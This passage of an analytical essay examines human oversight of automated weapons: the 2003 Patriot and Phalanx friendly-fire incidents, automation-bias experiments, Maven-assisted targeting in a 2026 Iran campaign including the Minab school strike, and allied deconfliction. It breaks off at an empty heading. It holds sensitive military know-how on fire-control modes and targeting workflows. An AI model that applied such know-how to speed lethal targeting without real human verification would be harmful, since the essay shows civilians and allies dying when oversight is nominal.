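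The argument for manual defence is that people have information the computer lacks, such as which flights are due back. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous situations badly, and people have to resolve those if they have the time and skill. Automatic fire is faster and can engage many targets at once. Supervised automatic fire is supposed to combine the advantages of both. Whether it does depends on what the supervisor can do in the time available, and Patriot's record in 2003 is the best public evidence on that.

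### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the RAF's own inquiry.

The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when Patriot misclassified the Tornado, which had just begun its descent, as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The display showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. Patriot's classification criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending jet met them. The RAF board thought the criteria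 should have been much tighter and based on the threat Iraq actually posed.

Because of several other failures, the crew had no information that contradicted the label. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, which every coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this operation "autonomous" because the battery was cut off, not because it fired by itself.

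The crew had about a minute to decide, which is a long time in missile defence. They lost the benefit of that time largely because the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little training in recognising false alarms. The board found that if they had delayed, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Investigators for US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the aircraft. They attributed the misidentification to its failed transponder and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a report from the US military's media service, DVIDS. The two accounts are compatible. A working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot, as the RAF board also said, but transponders fail, and an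 air defence system is badly set up if that failure is enough to get an aircrew killed.

After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, by Hawley's account, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at a battalion command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know which mode they were in or had forgotten. There was no missile, but the interceptor's own seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

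The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from Central Command, whose summary stated that operators at two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and that the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. If so, people misidentified a target and chose to fire, whereas in Hawley's account nobody intended the shot at that moment and the accident came from confusion about what the machine would do. Hawley's team had read documents from the official inquiries and interviewed people who knew the system, and his account explains how the mistake could happen, which Central Command's summary did not. But he had been warning the Army against relying on automatic mode since 1992, so he was not a neutral source.

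According to the Post, each report of the missile made the other operators more confident. A second report is strong evidence only if the second radar is unlikely to make the same mistake as the first. If interference affected both batteries, or one crew had heard the other's report before judging its own track, their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

The inquiries were harsh about crew training. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes the Army's board as calling the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The board criticised rote drills, which made crews fast at routines but no better at noticing when a routine didn't fit. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing said that officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years,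 and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied".

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, thought Patriot's "largely automatic" operating protocol was right for heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, batteries may have had friendly aircraft in view on millions of occasions, so even a very low error rate could kill somebody. The same errors produce a far higher rate when counted per engagement, because enemy missiles were so rare. Two of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The panel recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

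Hawley calls such shootdowns "normal accidents", a term for failures that are bound to occur eventually in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military cases that include the Vincennes and the 2003 shootdowns, traces them instead to the way armed forces buy and develop software. It describes an earlier Patriot failure in which the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but did not give it priority because they doubted that crews would leave the computer on for so long. Hawley's own evidence supports this explanation rather well and suggests that the 2003 shootdowns were avoidable. Operational tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, yet the developers did not fully fix the problem and crews were not trained to watch for it.

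### The Phalanx accidents

On 25 February 1991, off Kuwait, the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when it mistakenly fired a short burst at chaff, clouds of reflective material that confuse radar-guided missiles. The battleship USS Missouri, two to three miles away, had released the chaff. About four rounds hit the Missouri, and one went through a thin bulkhead into an empty cabin, but nobody was hurt.

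The Pentagon's account, GulfLINK's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, places the incident during a real attack, in which a British destroyer shot down an Iraqi missile, and reports that the gun malfunctioned. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, during a false alarm that began when another ship saw smoke from a burning oil well. The second version is more worrying because it involves no missile at all. The word "malfunction" is also doubtful. Chaff is meant to look like a target on radar, so a gun that fires at whatever looks like a target may have been working as designed.

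The second accident happened on 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii. An American A-6E Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri to shoot at. The ship's Phalanx locked on to the aircraft and fired at about 50 rounds a second. Both aviators ejected, and the Yugiri's crew picked them up within minutes.

The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that Japanese investigators found the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain had failed to notice. People had at first suspected a mechanical fault in the gun, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Nobody had expected the gun to tell a tow plane from a target, which it could not do, so the safeguard was a person whose job was to wait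 until the plane was clear.

Of these four accidents, the Jarrett's is the clearest case of a machine picking the wrong target with no human decision at that moment. The F/A-18 accident is another if Hawley's account is right. In the other two, a person gave the order to fire or pressed ahead with a launch, and the machine mislabeled the target or aimed at the wrong object.

### Why a veto can be nominal

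A person who can stop a machine from firing adds safety only if they notice the problem, know something the machine doesn't and have time to act. In the 3-second case above, there is no time to act. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, but all they knew about the sky was what their screen showed, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it.

Operators can struggle to stay attentive even when they have good information. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre after the 2003 shootdowns, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very bad at this kind of work. They lose track of the situation while the machine runs well, and in an emergency they spend the first part of it working out what is going on. Long stretches without errors make the problem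 worse because they give operators reason to stop checking.

The organisation can also make a veto hard to use. An operator who has learned to trust the system without question will need unusual confidence to overrule it when a missile appears to be on the way. Yet the Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, and Central Command took no disciplinary action. In his view, an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and the official requirement for "positive human control" has often meant little more than having somebody at the console.

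Training can improve this up to a point. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's handling of Aegis and concludes that doctrine, training and certification can create or reduce over-reliance. It adds that mishaps remain possible, as the Gettysburg incident later showed. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American advocacy group, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a weapon reaches its users. That seems too strong for Patriot, since the Army changed its training and firing procedures after 2003. But training could not have given the operators a point of control that the software did not have.

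### Experiments on automation bias

The shootdowns suggest that operators trusted Patriot too much, but two accidents cannot show how common such overtrust is. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Japan, Russia and the United States. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden.

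In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the advice was right. In the control rounds, participants received no advice.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know. Participants who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

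These rates are hard to interpret because they count switches to right and wrong advice alike, and following good advice is not a bias. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct out of 5 in practice, when guessing would give 2.5, so deferring to almost any adviser was sensible. But 23% may understate how readily they deferred. If right and wrong advice were equally common, about half of it contradicted the participant's first answer. Assuming that people switched only when contradicted, they switched in nearly half of those cases.

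The experiment also gives reason to doubt that machines have a special influence over people. When both advisers had extensive training, participants changed their answers more often on the human's advice. They preferred the AI only when both were still in training. Apparent automation bias may partly be ordinary deference to anyone described as an expert.

None of the participants took part as a serving operator. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little for a simple identification task, but a survey also lacks a commander, doctrine and an incoming missile. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) moved closer to military users in *What is Human in Judgment?*, which tested cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for both automation bias and undue distrust of algorithms. Cadets have military training, but they have not spent months at a console watching a system work correctly, which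 is the experience Hawley blames for complacency.

### The case for automatic fire against mass attacks

Refusing to automate can also kill people. When an Iraqi jet attacked the USS Stark in 1987, the frigate's Phalanx gun was in "standby mode", according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. A lookout reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to the officer who needed it. The first missile hit about a minute after the crew had put the gun on standby, and the second hit 20 to 30 seconds later. It is unknown whether the gun would have stopped either missile, but in automatic mode it would not have depended on the lookout's report.

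The argument is stronger for a saturation attack, in which an enemy fires more missiles than the defenders can handle at once. In the illustrative budget, five slow missiles were already too many for one officer. Adding officers helps, but they also need time to make sure they don't choose the same targets. An enemy who knows that a ship requires a person's approval for every shot can work out how many missiles it takes to overwhelm that person.

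Hawley, for all his criticism, accepts that defence against large numbers of ballistic missiles clearly requires a high level of automation, and that operators who trust the machine too little can lose the battle by interfering. The 2003 war offers some support. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, with no damage or deaths on the ground. But nine missiles over 30 days were too few to be a saturation attack, so this shows that the system worked against missiles, not that it needed to be automatic most of the time.

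The reaction to the shootdowns shows the opposite risk, that a battery may be unable to fire in time. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence, so each shot needed the Air Force's specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war, and that it was luck that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

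Those who favour automatic fire are right about a mass attack by fast missiles, where requiring manual approval leaves almost no defence. Their argument doesn't extend to the hours or weeks before and after such an attack, when most of what a ship or battery detects is harmless and a person has time to check.

### Limits on automatic fire

Commanders can avoid an all-or-nothing choice by allowing automatic fire only under narrow conditions. For example, a ship's system might be allowed to fire by itself for the next ten minutes, but only at objects approaching from the likely direction of attack, below 30 metres and faster than 250 metres a second. Any other shot would need a person's approval. These numbers are illustrative, but they reserve automatic fire for the targets that leave the crew least time to respond.

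A limit on target types would have addressed the Tornado case most directly, since the RAF board complained that Patriot's criteria covered far more than Iraq's weapons. A speed and height limit would also exclude a climbing airliner like Iran Air 655. Such a limit would not have protected the F/A-18 if Hawley is right, because the false track already looked like the type of target the system was meant to shoot down.

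Sector limits on automatic fire protect things whose position the crew knows. The Jarrett's crew could have blocked the Phalanx from firing towards the Missouri, but this would have left that side open to a missile. Any limit leaves a similar gap. An attacker who learns the speed threshold can send slower weapons, and one who learns which sector the gun covers can attack from another direction. Slower weapons at least give the crew time to respond by hand, but an attack from an unexpected direction may not.

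Time limits guard against complacency. If automatic mode switches itself off after ten minutes, the crew has to decide again whether the threat is still there, and cannot leave the mode on through a quiet night while friendly aircraft are returning. But each automatic change also makes it easier to lose track of the current mode. The standby arrangement of April 2003 was itself a compromise between automatic and manual fire, and by Hawley's account it failed because the man giving the order did not have the current mode in mind. A timer would need a countdown that everyone can see and a simple way to extend it. Otherwise it could run out during a raid and leave the ship's gun on standby, as the Stark's was.

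## Choosing targets faster with AI

A force planning an attack can mostly choose its own pace, unlike a ship's crew that has to respond to incoming missiles. A headquarters building will still be there tomorrow, so if planners want another day to check who uses it, often only their own side's deadline prevents them from taking it.

Planners have reasons to hurry. If the first strikes hit all their targets at once, the enemy has less time to move its missile launchers or send its ships to sea. Speed matters most for targets that move. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran by early April 2026, according to IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran*. He said that more than 4,000 of them were "dynamic", meaning that they emerged in real time. Planners had presumably listed the other 9,000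 or so beforehand. Working faster on those can still gain surprise and require fewer staff, but it leaves less time for somebody to notice that the list is wrong.

### How a target passes through Maven

Defense One (2026) divides American targeting into six steps. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for units.

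The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, puts much of this work on one screen. It first combines data from different sources on a map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at Central Command drew on 179 sources in 2024. Such sources can include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Computer-vision models then search the imagery for objects of military interest and draw a yellow box around each one, and analysts are supposed to confirm or correct the labels.

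An operator can then select a detection as a target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can also have the software list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. Language models help by searching thousands of detections for patterns over time and answering analysts' questions in ordinary English. Next, an algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons for the strike and ranks them by time to target, distance and fuel. A person picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

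The labels for a moving launcher and a fixed building can come from different places before they reach that screen. When software has just labeled a launcher, an analyst can check the label against live video. A building's label may come from a database, where somebody attached it years ago. Showing that label on a map with 178 other sources doesn't update it unless a person or a program compares them and notices a conflict.

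The best-known measure of how much labour Maven saves comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. However, CSIS gives no error rate for either group, and the smaller group was working in an exercise rather than a war.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that before such software his people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If a target used to take 100 minutes and software makes collection ten times as fast, collection takes 9.7 minutes and analysis still takes 3. Commanders can then process nearly eight times as many targets with the same three minutes of analysis for each, or process the same number and spend 90 minutes analysing each one. CSIS holds that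 Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, which is true in principle but depends on which option commanders choose.

### The pace of the 2026 campaign

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). Central Command counted more than 5,000 in the first ten days, as Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* reports. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total at more than 11,000 by 28 March, and U.S. Central Command raised it to more than 13,000 by 6 April. Dividing each period by the number of targets gives the average interval between them:

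| Period, starting 28 February | Targets struck (at least) | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1 min 26 s |
| First 10 days | 5,000 | 2 min 53 s |
| First 29 days | 11,000 | 3 min 48 s |
| First 38 days | 13,000 | 4 min 13 s |

These intervals are not review times, because many people can review targets at once and can start before the war does. Review time depends on the number of reviewers:

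Minutes per target = (review teams × minutes each team works) ÷ number of targets

Suppose that 20 teams each work 12 hours a day, for a total of 14,400 minutes, and that each target needs only one team. The teams could spend 144 minutes on each target if there were 100 targets a day, about 14 minutes if there were 1,000, and about 7 if there were 2,000. These staffing figures are invented, and a real target passes through several specialists, which would leave each specialist even less time per target.

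The same 20 teams could also have spent 144 minutes on each of the first 1,000 targets by starting ten days earlier. The pace was highest on the first day, when the United States had the most control over timing. It fell to roughly 440 targets a day over the next nine days and to about 220 a day between 28 March and 6 April.

Listing more targets also produces more mistakes, even if reviewers stay just as accurate. If one listed target in 200 is wrong, a list of 100 will probably contain at most one error, while a list of 13,000 will contain about 65.

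Commanders credited AI with much of the speed. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or even days, and that people would always make the final decision to shoot. He did not name the tools, according to DefenseScoop. The next day, at a Palantir conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described Maven as replacing eight or nine separate systems. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes the Washington Post, whose sources said that Maven, together with the language model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them.

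It is harder to tell how much of the campaign's scale came from software. CSIS describes the first day's 1,000 targets as ten times what was possible before Maven. But Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Cooper called the opening attack nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, which was planned without Maven. Perhaps the tenfold figure describes how many targets planners can process, since the number of aircraft and missiles also limits how many a force can hit.

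### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard navy base. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 teachers, and Amnesty International's count of 156 people, including 120 children.

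Experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The missiles apparently hit where they were aimed, but the building had been misidentified.

In 2013 the school and the base shared one compound. By 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, and a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them, but in a tool that was not connected to the main target database. Staff reviewed the site several times without correcting the record, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Officers at Central Command then used outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data to create the strike coordinates,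 as The New York Times (2026) reported in March.

The Pentagon's target-development software carried alerts that some old records needed checking again, and senior commanders set these aside for "expediency", according to sources quoted by Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that analysts had started with mobile and more threatening targets and had not got through the rest. That order made some sense, because a launcher's recorded position can be useless within hours, but records of buildings can also go out of date, for example when a building becomes a school.

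Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. The team's reviews had become routine in recent years but were not compulsory. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

### AI's part in the strike

Investigators' accounts connect Maven to the strike in two ways. The school, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, was entered into Maven with other possible targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some Central Command staff also relied too much on the software, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. The officials who described the inquiry also said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. That figure does not show how long it took to approve the school as a target.

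These officials took part in the Pentagon's inquiry but spoke anonymously and could share only some of what they knew. Other officials had told The New York Times in March that the error was human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

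All of these statements could be true. Maven may have worked as its makers intended but relied on a wrong record, while the people using it assumed that it had checked the record. The experiments with aircraft pictures did not test this kind of automation bias, in which staff would have trusted the software to make a check it may not have been designed to make. The old label could also have led to the same strike without any AI. A slower process would have given people more chances to find the mistake, though they had already missed it for years when the work was much slower.

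It isn't publicly known whether an algorithm or a person first proposed the school as a target for the opening day, what Maven showed about the age of the record, or whether anyone looked at a recent image. It also isn't known whether Claude was involved. According to Amnesty International USA, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said he did not know whether or how the military had used it to select targets.

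Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence for anything that should disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Such checks are the best argument for more software in targeting, because a program could compare every listed building with recent imagery or a public map without being affected by fatigue. But somebody still has to act on the warnings, and commanders had reportedly set warnings aside at Minab.

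### The investigation and the duty to verify

The Pentagon opened its full investigation in March. The investigating officer, who came from outside Central Command, submitted findings in April, and the command has held them since. By early July nobody had ordered the usual deeper review by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Cohen's sources called the lack of a review unprecedented for such an important strike, while a US official said the investigation was meant to replace that review. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were planning to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

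The UN experts reported in September that they had reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. They found that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The State Department rejected the findings. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the experts also said that American planners relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. That does not fit easily with leaks from the Pentagon's inquiry, according to which the building was on the target list because of an old label.

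The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and could do little to verify their target. The planners of the February attack had a fixed target, a building, and satellite images of it going back years. Their own government set their deadline, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault had compressed the time for choosing targets.

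### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what American forces attack. It did not announce or publish the new text, but Bloomberg News obtained and reviewed it. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes an expected move from "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which put the person "on the loop". The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

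They also caution against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix warns that automation does not replace human thinking. The Joint Staff says the revision came out of a process lasting several years, so the war with Iran may have had little influence on it.

Asked about the document, the Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement is consistent with the doctrine because it describes present practice, while the chapter describes a possible future. Any change would also have to fit the Pentagon's separate policy on approving autonomous weapons, which is itself under revision. The chapter's meaning depends largely on what "actions" covers, since an AI initiates an action both when it sends a drone to take another look at a building and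 when it launches a missile at it.

The Pentagon's assurance is also weaker than it sounds, because it guarantees that a person makes the decision but not that they have the time or information to make it well. The strike on Minab met it, as far as anyone knows, since people approved the target.

The case for letting AI act first is strongest for mobile launchers, which may move away before a person can review the information on screen. It is much weaker for fixed buildings, because a person can nearly always take another hour to check the target.

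### How a fast attack can look like the start of a larger one

Speed creates another risk even when every target is correct. A government under attack sees only what has been hit and has to guess what comes next. It can infer very little from strikes on radars, command posts and naval bases, because an attacker might begin with them in a small operation or a large one. For example, an attacker might destroy radars so that its aircraft can get home from a single raid, or so that it can bomb for weeks to bring down the government.

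The damage also makes the attacker's intentions harder to guess. Without radars, the defender cannot tell whether a second wave is coming, and losing command posts makes it hard to collect reports or restrain its own units. It may also expect to lose any unfired missiles by evening, which gives it a reason to fire them now. If it does, and the attacker had meant to stop after one round, the result is inadvertent escalation. The danger is greatest when the command posts also control nuclear weapons.

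An attack on 50 sites over a week leaves pauses in which the attacker can announce that it has finished or pass a message through a third country, but an attack on 1,000 sites in a day leaves hardly any. A Harvard study group similarly warns in the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* that excessive use of AI in military decisions could lead to unintended engagements and leave less room for timely diplomacy.

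Faster targeting can affect a crisis before anyone fires. Crisis stability means that neither side feels pressed to strike first. It suffers when a government believes that a rival could disable most of its own forces in a day, because waiting then looks dangerous. But a force that can draw up a target list in minutes has less need to strike early and can give talks more time. This reassures the other side only if that side believes the force will wait.

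The war with Iran does not settle the matter. The first targets included Revolutionary Guard headquarters, air defences, communications, missile sites and warships, and planners wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, so anyone in Tehran who took the first explosions for the start of a major war was right. Caine's figures, published by the U.S. Department of War, list more than 2,000 command posts and similar sites destroyed and more than 1,500 air-defence targets struck. Iran still retaliated despite the speed of the attack, though it might have fired more after a slower one.

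## Keeping many forces in one space from shooting at each other

During the opening strikes of 2026, American aircraft flew through the airspace of Gulf states that were using their own fighters and air-defense batteries to shoot at Iranian drones and missiles. Each state had its own commanders and rules for opening fire. Forces in this position rely on a few tools to avoid shooting at each other, most of which work fairly well within one command but less well as more commands join.

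### The tools

Shared IFF codes are the fastest tool because a coded reply takes less than a second and operators don't have to talk to each other. The encrypted modes require both forces to have compatible equipment and the same key, which changes on a schedule. If an air force loads an expired key, all its aircraft will show up as unknown. Governments are also reluctant to give keys to partners they don't fully trust, so some allies fall back on older, unencrypted codes that an enemy can imitate. Even the older codes have to be loaded, and the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had not loaded them.

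A common air picture is a shared map that merges every participant's radar tracks and position reports. When several commands share it, somebody has to decide what each partner may see, and secret flights tend to be left off. Merging also creates errors. If two ships' radars are slightly out of alignment, one aircraft can appear as two tracks, and its identification friend or foe (IFF) reply may attach to only one of them.

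Flight corridors and altitude blocks separate aircraft by location. A corridor is a lane in which gunners hold their fire so that friendly aircraft can return, and an altitude block reserves a layer of air, for example everything below 3,000 metres for drones. Neither needs electronics, but everyone must have the current day's version. One headquarters can put all the lanes, heights and times into a single daily order, but if two headquarters issue separate orders, somebody has to compare them. Pilots may still leave a lane if they are short of fuel or evading a missile.

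Liaison officers sit in another force's headquarters and answer questions such as "Is that one yours?" If each of eight forces sends one officer to each of the others, they need 56 officers, or 168 to cover three shifts a day. A joint centre needs only eight per shift, one from each force. But liaison officers can pass on only what their own command has told them.

To avoid shooting civilians, forces send notices to airlines and shipping companies and declare exclusion zones, where they warn that they may fire on anything that enters. An effective zone removes most of the harmless traffic, so an alarm inside it is more likely to indicate a real threat. But issuing a notice reveals in advance where the military expects to fight, and a zone protects only craft that know about it and can go elsewhere, which they cannot do in a strait 21 miles wide. When several commands operate in the same area,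 one navy may also permit a ship to enter a zone that another navy considers closed.

### Pairs and encounters

The number of relationships grows much faster than the number of forces. Among n forces there are:

Pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Eight forces make 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2) that must be able to recognise each other, and a ninth force adds eight more. Suppose the arrangements between any two forces (codes, data links, flight plans) have a 99% chance of being in order on a given day.

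| Forces | Pairs | Chance that every pair's arrangements are in order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99% |
| 4 | 6 | 94% |
| 8 | 28 | 75% |
| 16 | 120 | 30% |

The main argument for a joint centre is that it cuts the 28 links between the eight forces to eight. However, a mistake at the centre can reach all the forces at once.

Rare errors also add up over time. Call it an encounter whenever a crew has to judge a craft that it should not attack. With 500 encounters a day there are 182,500 in a year. If the chance of wrongful fire is 1 in 100,000 each time, then:

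Chance of at least one in a year = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^182,500 ≈ 84%

The average is 1.8 such errors a year. If crews were ten times as reliable, the chance of at least one in a year would fall to about 17%. To get it below 5%, they could make only about one such error in 3.6 million encounters. The inputs to this calculation are invented. In the 2026 war, friendly fire shot down American fighters in at least two incidents in a little over nine months, which is close to the calculated rate, but nobody has published a count of encounters, so the match doesn't show that the inputs are realistic.

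The formula assumes that errors are independent, so one error doesn't change the chance of another. Real errors cluster, because a wrong code or a frightening raid affects many encounters at once. If wrongful shots always came in threes, the average would still be 1.8 a year, but the chance of a year with any would drop to about 46%, and those years would be worse, with at least three wrongful shots each.

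Clustering also makes an annual average a poor guide to the risk on a particular day. Suppose the error rate is 1 in a million on 355 days of the year, and ten days of heavy attack account for the rest of the annual average of 1.8. The chance of a wrongful shot is then about 1 in 2,000 on an ordinary day and about 15% on each day of heavy attack. A force that has gone months without an accident may just not have faced a heavy attack in that time.

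### The frigate Hessen, February 2024

The German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American drone within days of the German parliament approving the ship's part in the European Union's Operation Aspides on 23 February 2024. Aspides was one of two naval missions protecting merchant ships from the Houthis in the Red Sea that month. It was a week old, with a Greek admiral in charge ashore and an Italian one at sea. The other mission, the American-led Operation Prosperity Guardian, came under a task force called CTF 153, with headquarters in Bahrain.

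In *Analyzing the German Frigate Hessen's Near-Miss of a U.S. Drone*, Stenzel, a German army colonel, and Posey, an American naval officer, date the incident to 26 February. A US official quoted by Sprenger of Defense News gave the 27th. By their account, the Hessen detected a drone approaching while at least 15 merchant ships were nearby, and got no IFF signal from it. The crew bypassed their own mission's flagship and asked CTF 153 directly for an update on the air picture. The answer led them to conclude that the drone must be hostile, and the ship's commander decided to fire. Both missiles missed the drone, an MQ-9 Reaper, which flew on undamaged.

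The crew did check with allied forces, which the Gettysburg's crew failed to do later that year, but it didn't help. Stenzel and Posey think that CTF 153 either did not know about the Reaper or could not share what it knew, possibly because the mission was classified. A German defence spokesman, quoted in The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone*, gave a slightly different account, saying that communications with allied operators "didn't work" and that other warships in the area did not know the drone's flight plan. In both accounts, the crew treated the drone as an enemy's because nobody claimed it. That inference is reliable only if the crew can check with every possible friendly owner, and they could not.

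Lack of time doesn't explain the error. The radar that guides the Hessen's missiles can track targets about 93 miles away, and a Reaper, which cruises at 170 to 200 miles an hour, takes about half an hour to fly that far. The crew may have picked it up when it was closer, but they still had far more than the few seconds they would have against a fast missile.

Old equipment contributed to the mistake. More modern systems can compare a target's electronic signature with a library of known signatures, and Stenzel and Posey think one could have recognised the Reaper without a transponder. The German navy had known of this gap since 2006. Stenzel and Posey also suspect that the missiles missed because of a problem in the fire control system, which was built to counter supersonic bombers and may have handled a slow drone badly.

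The head of the German navy called the crew's actions a "textbook solution" and said he would have done the same. He may well have been right about the procedure, but if so, that is worrying, because the same procedure would produce the same result with the next unannounced drone. The US military and the EU reviewed how they kept their aircraft apart, and the German spokesman said corrective measures were already in place.

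### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

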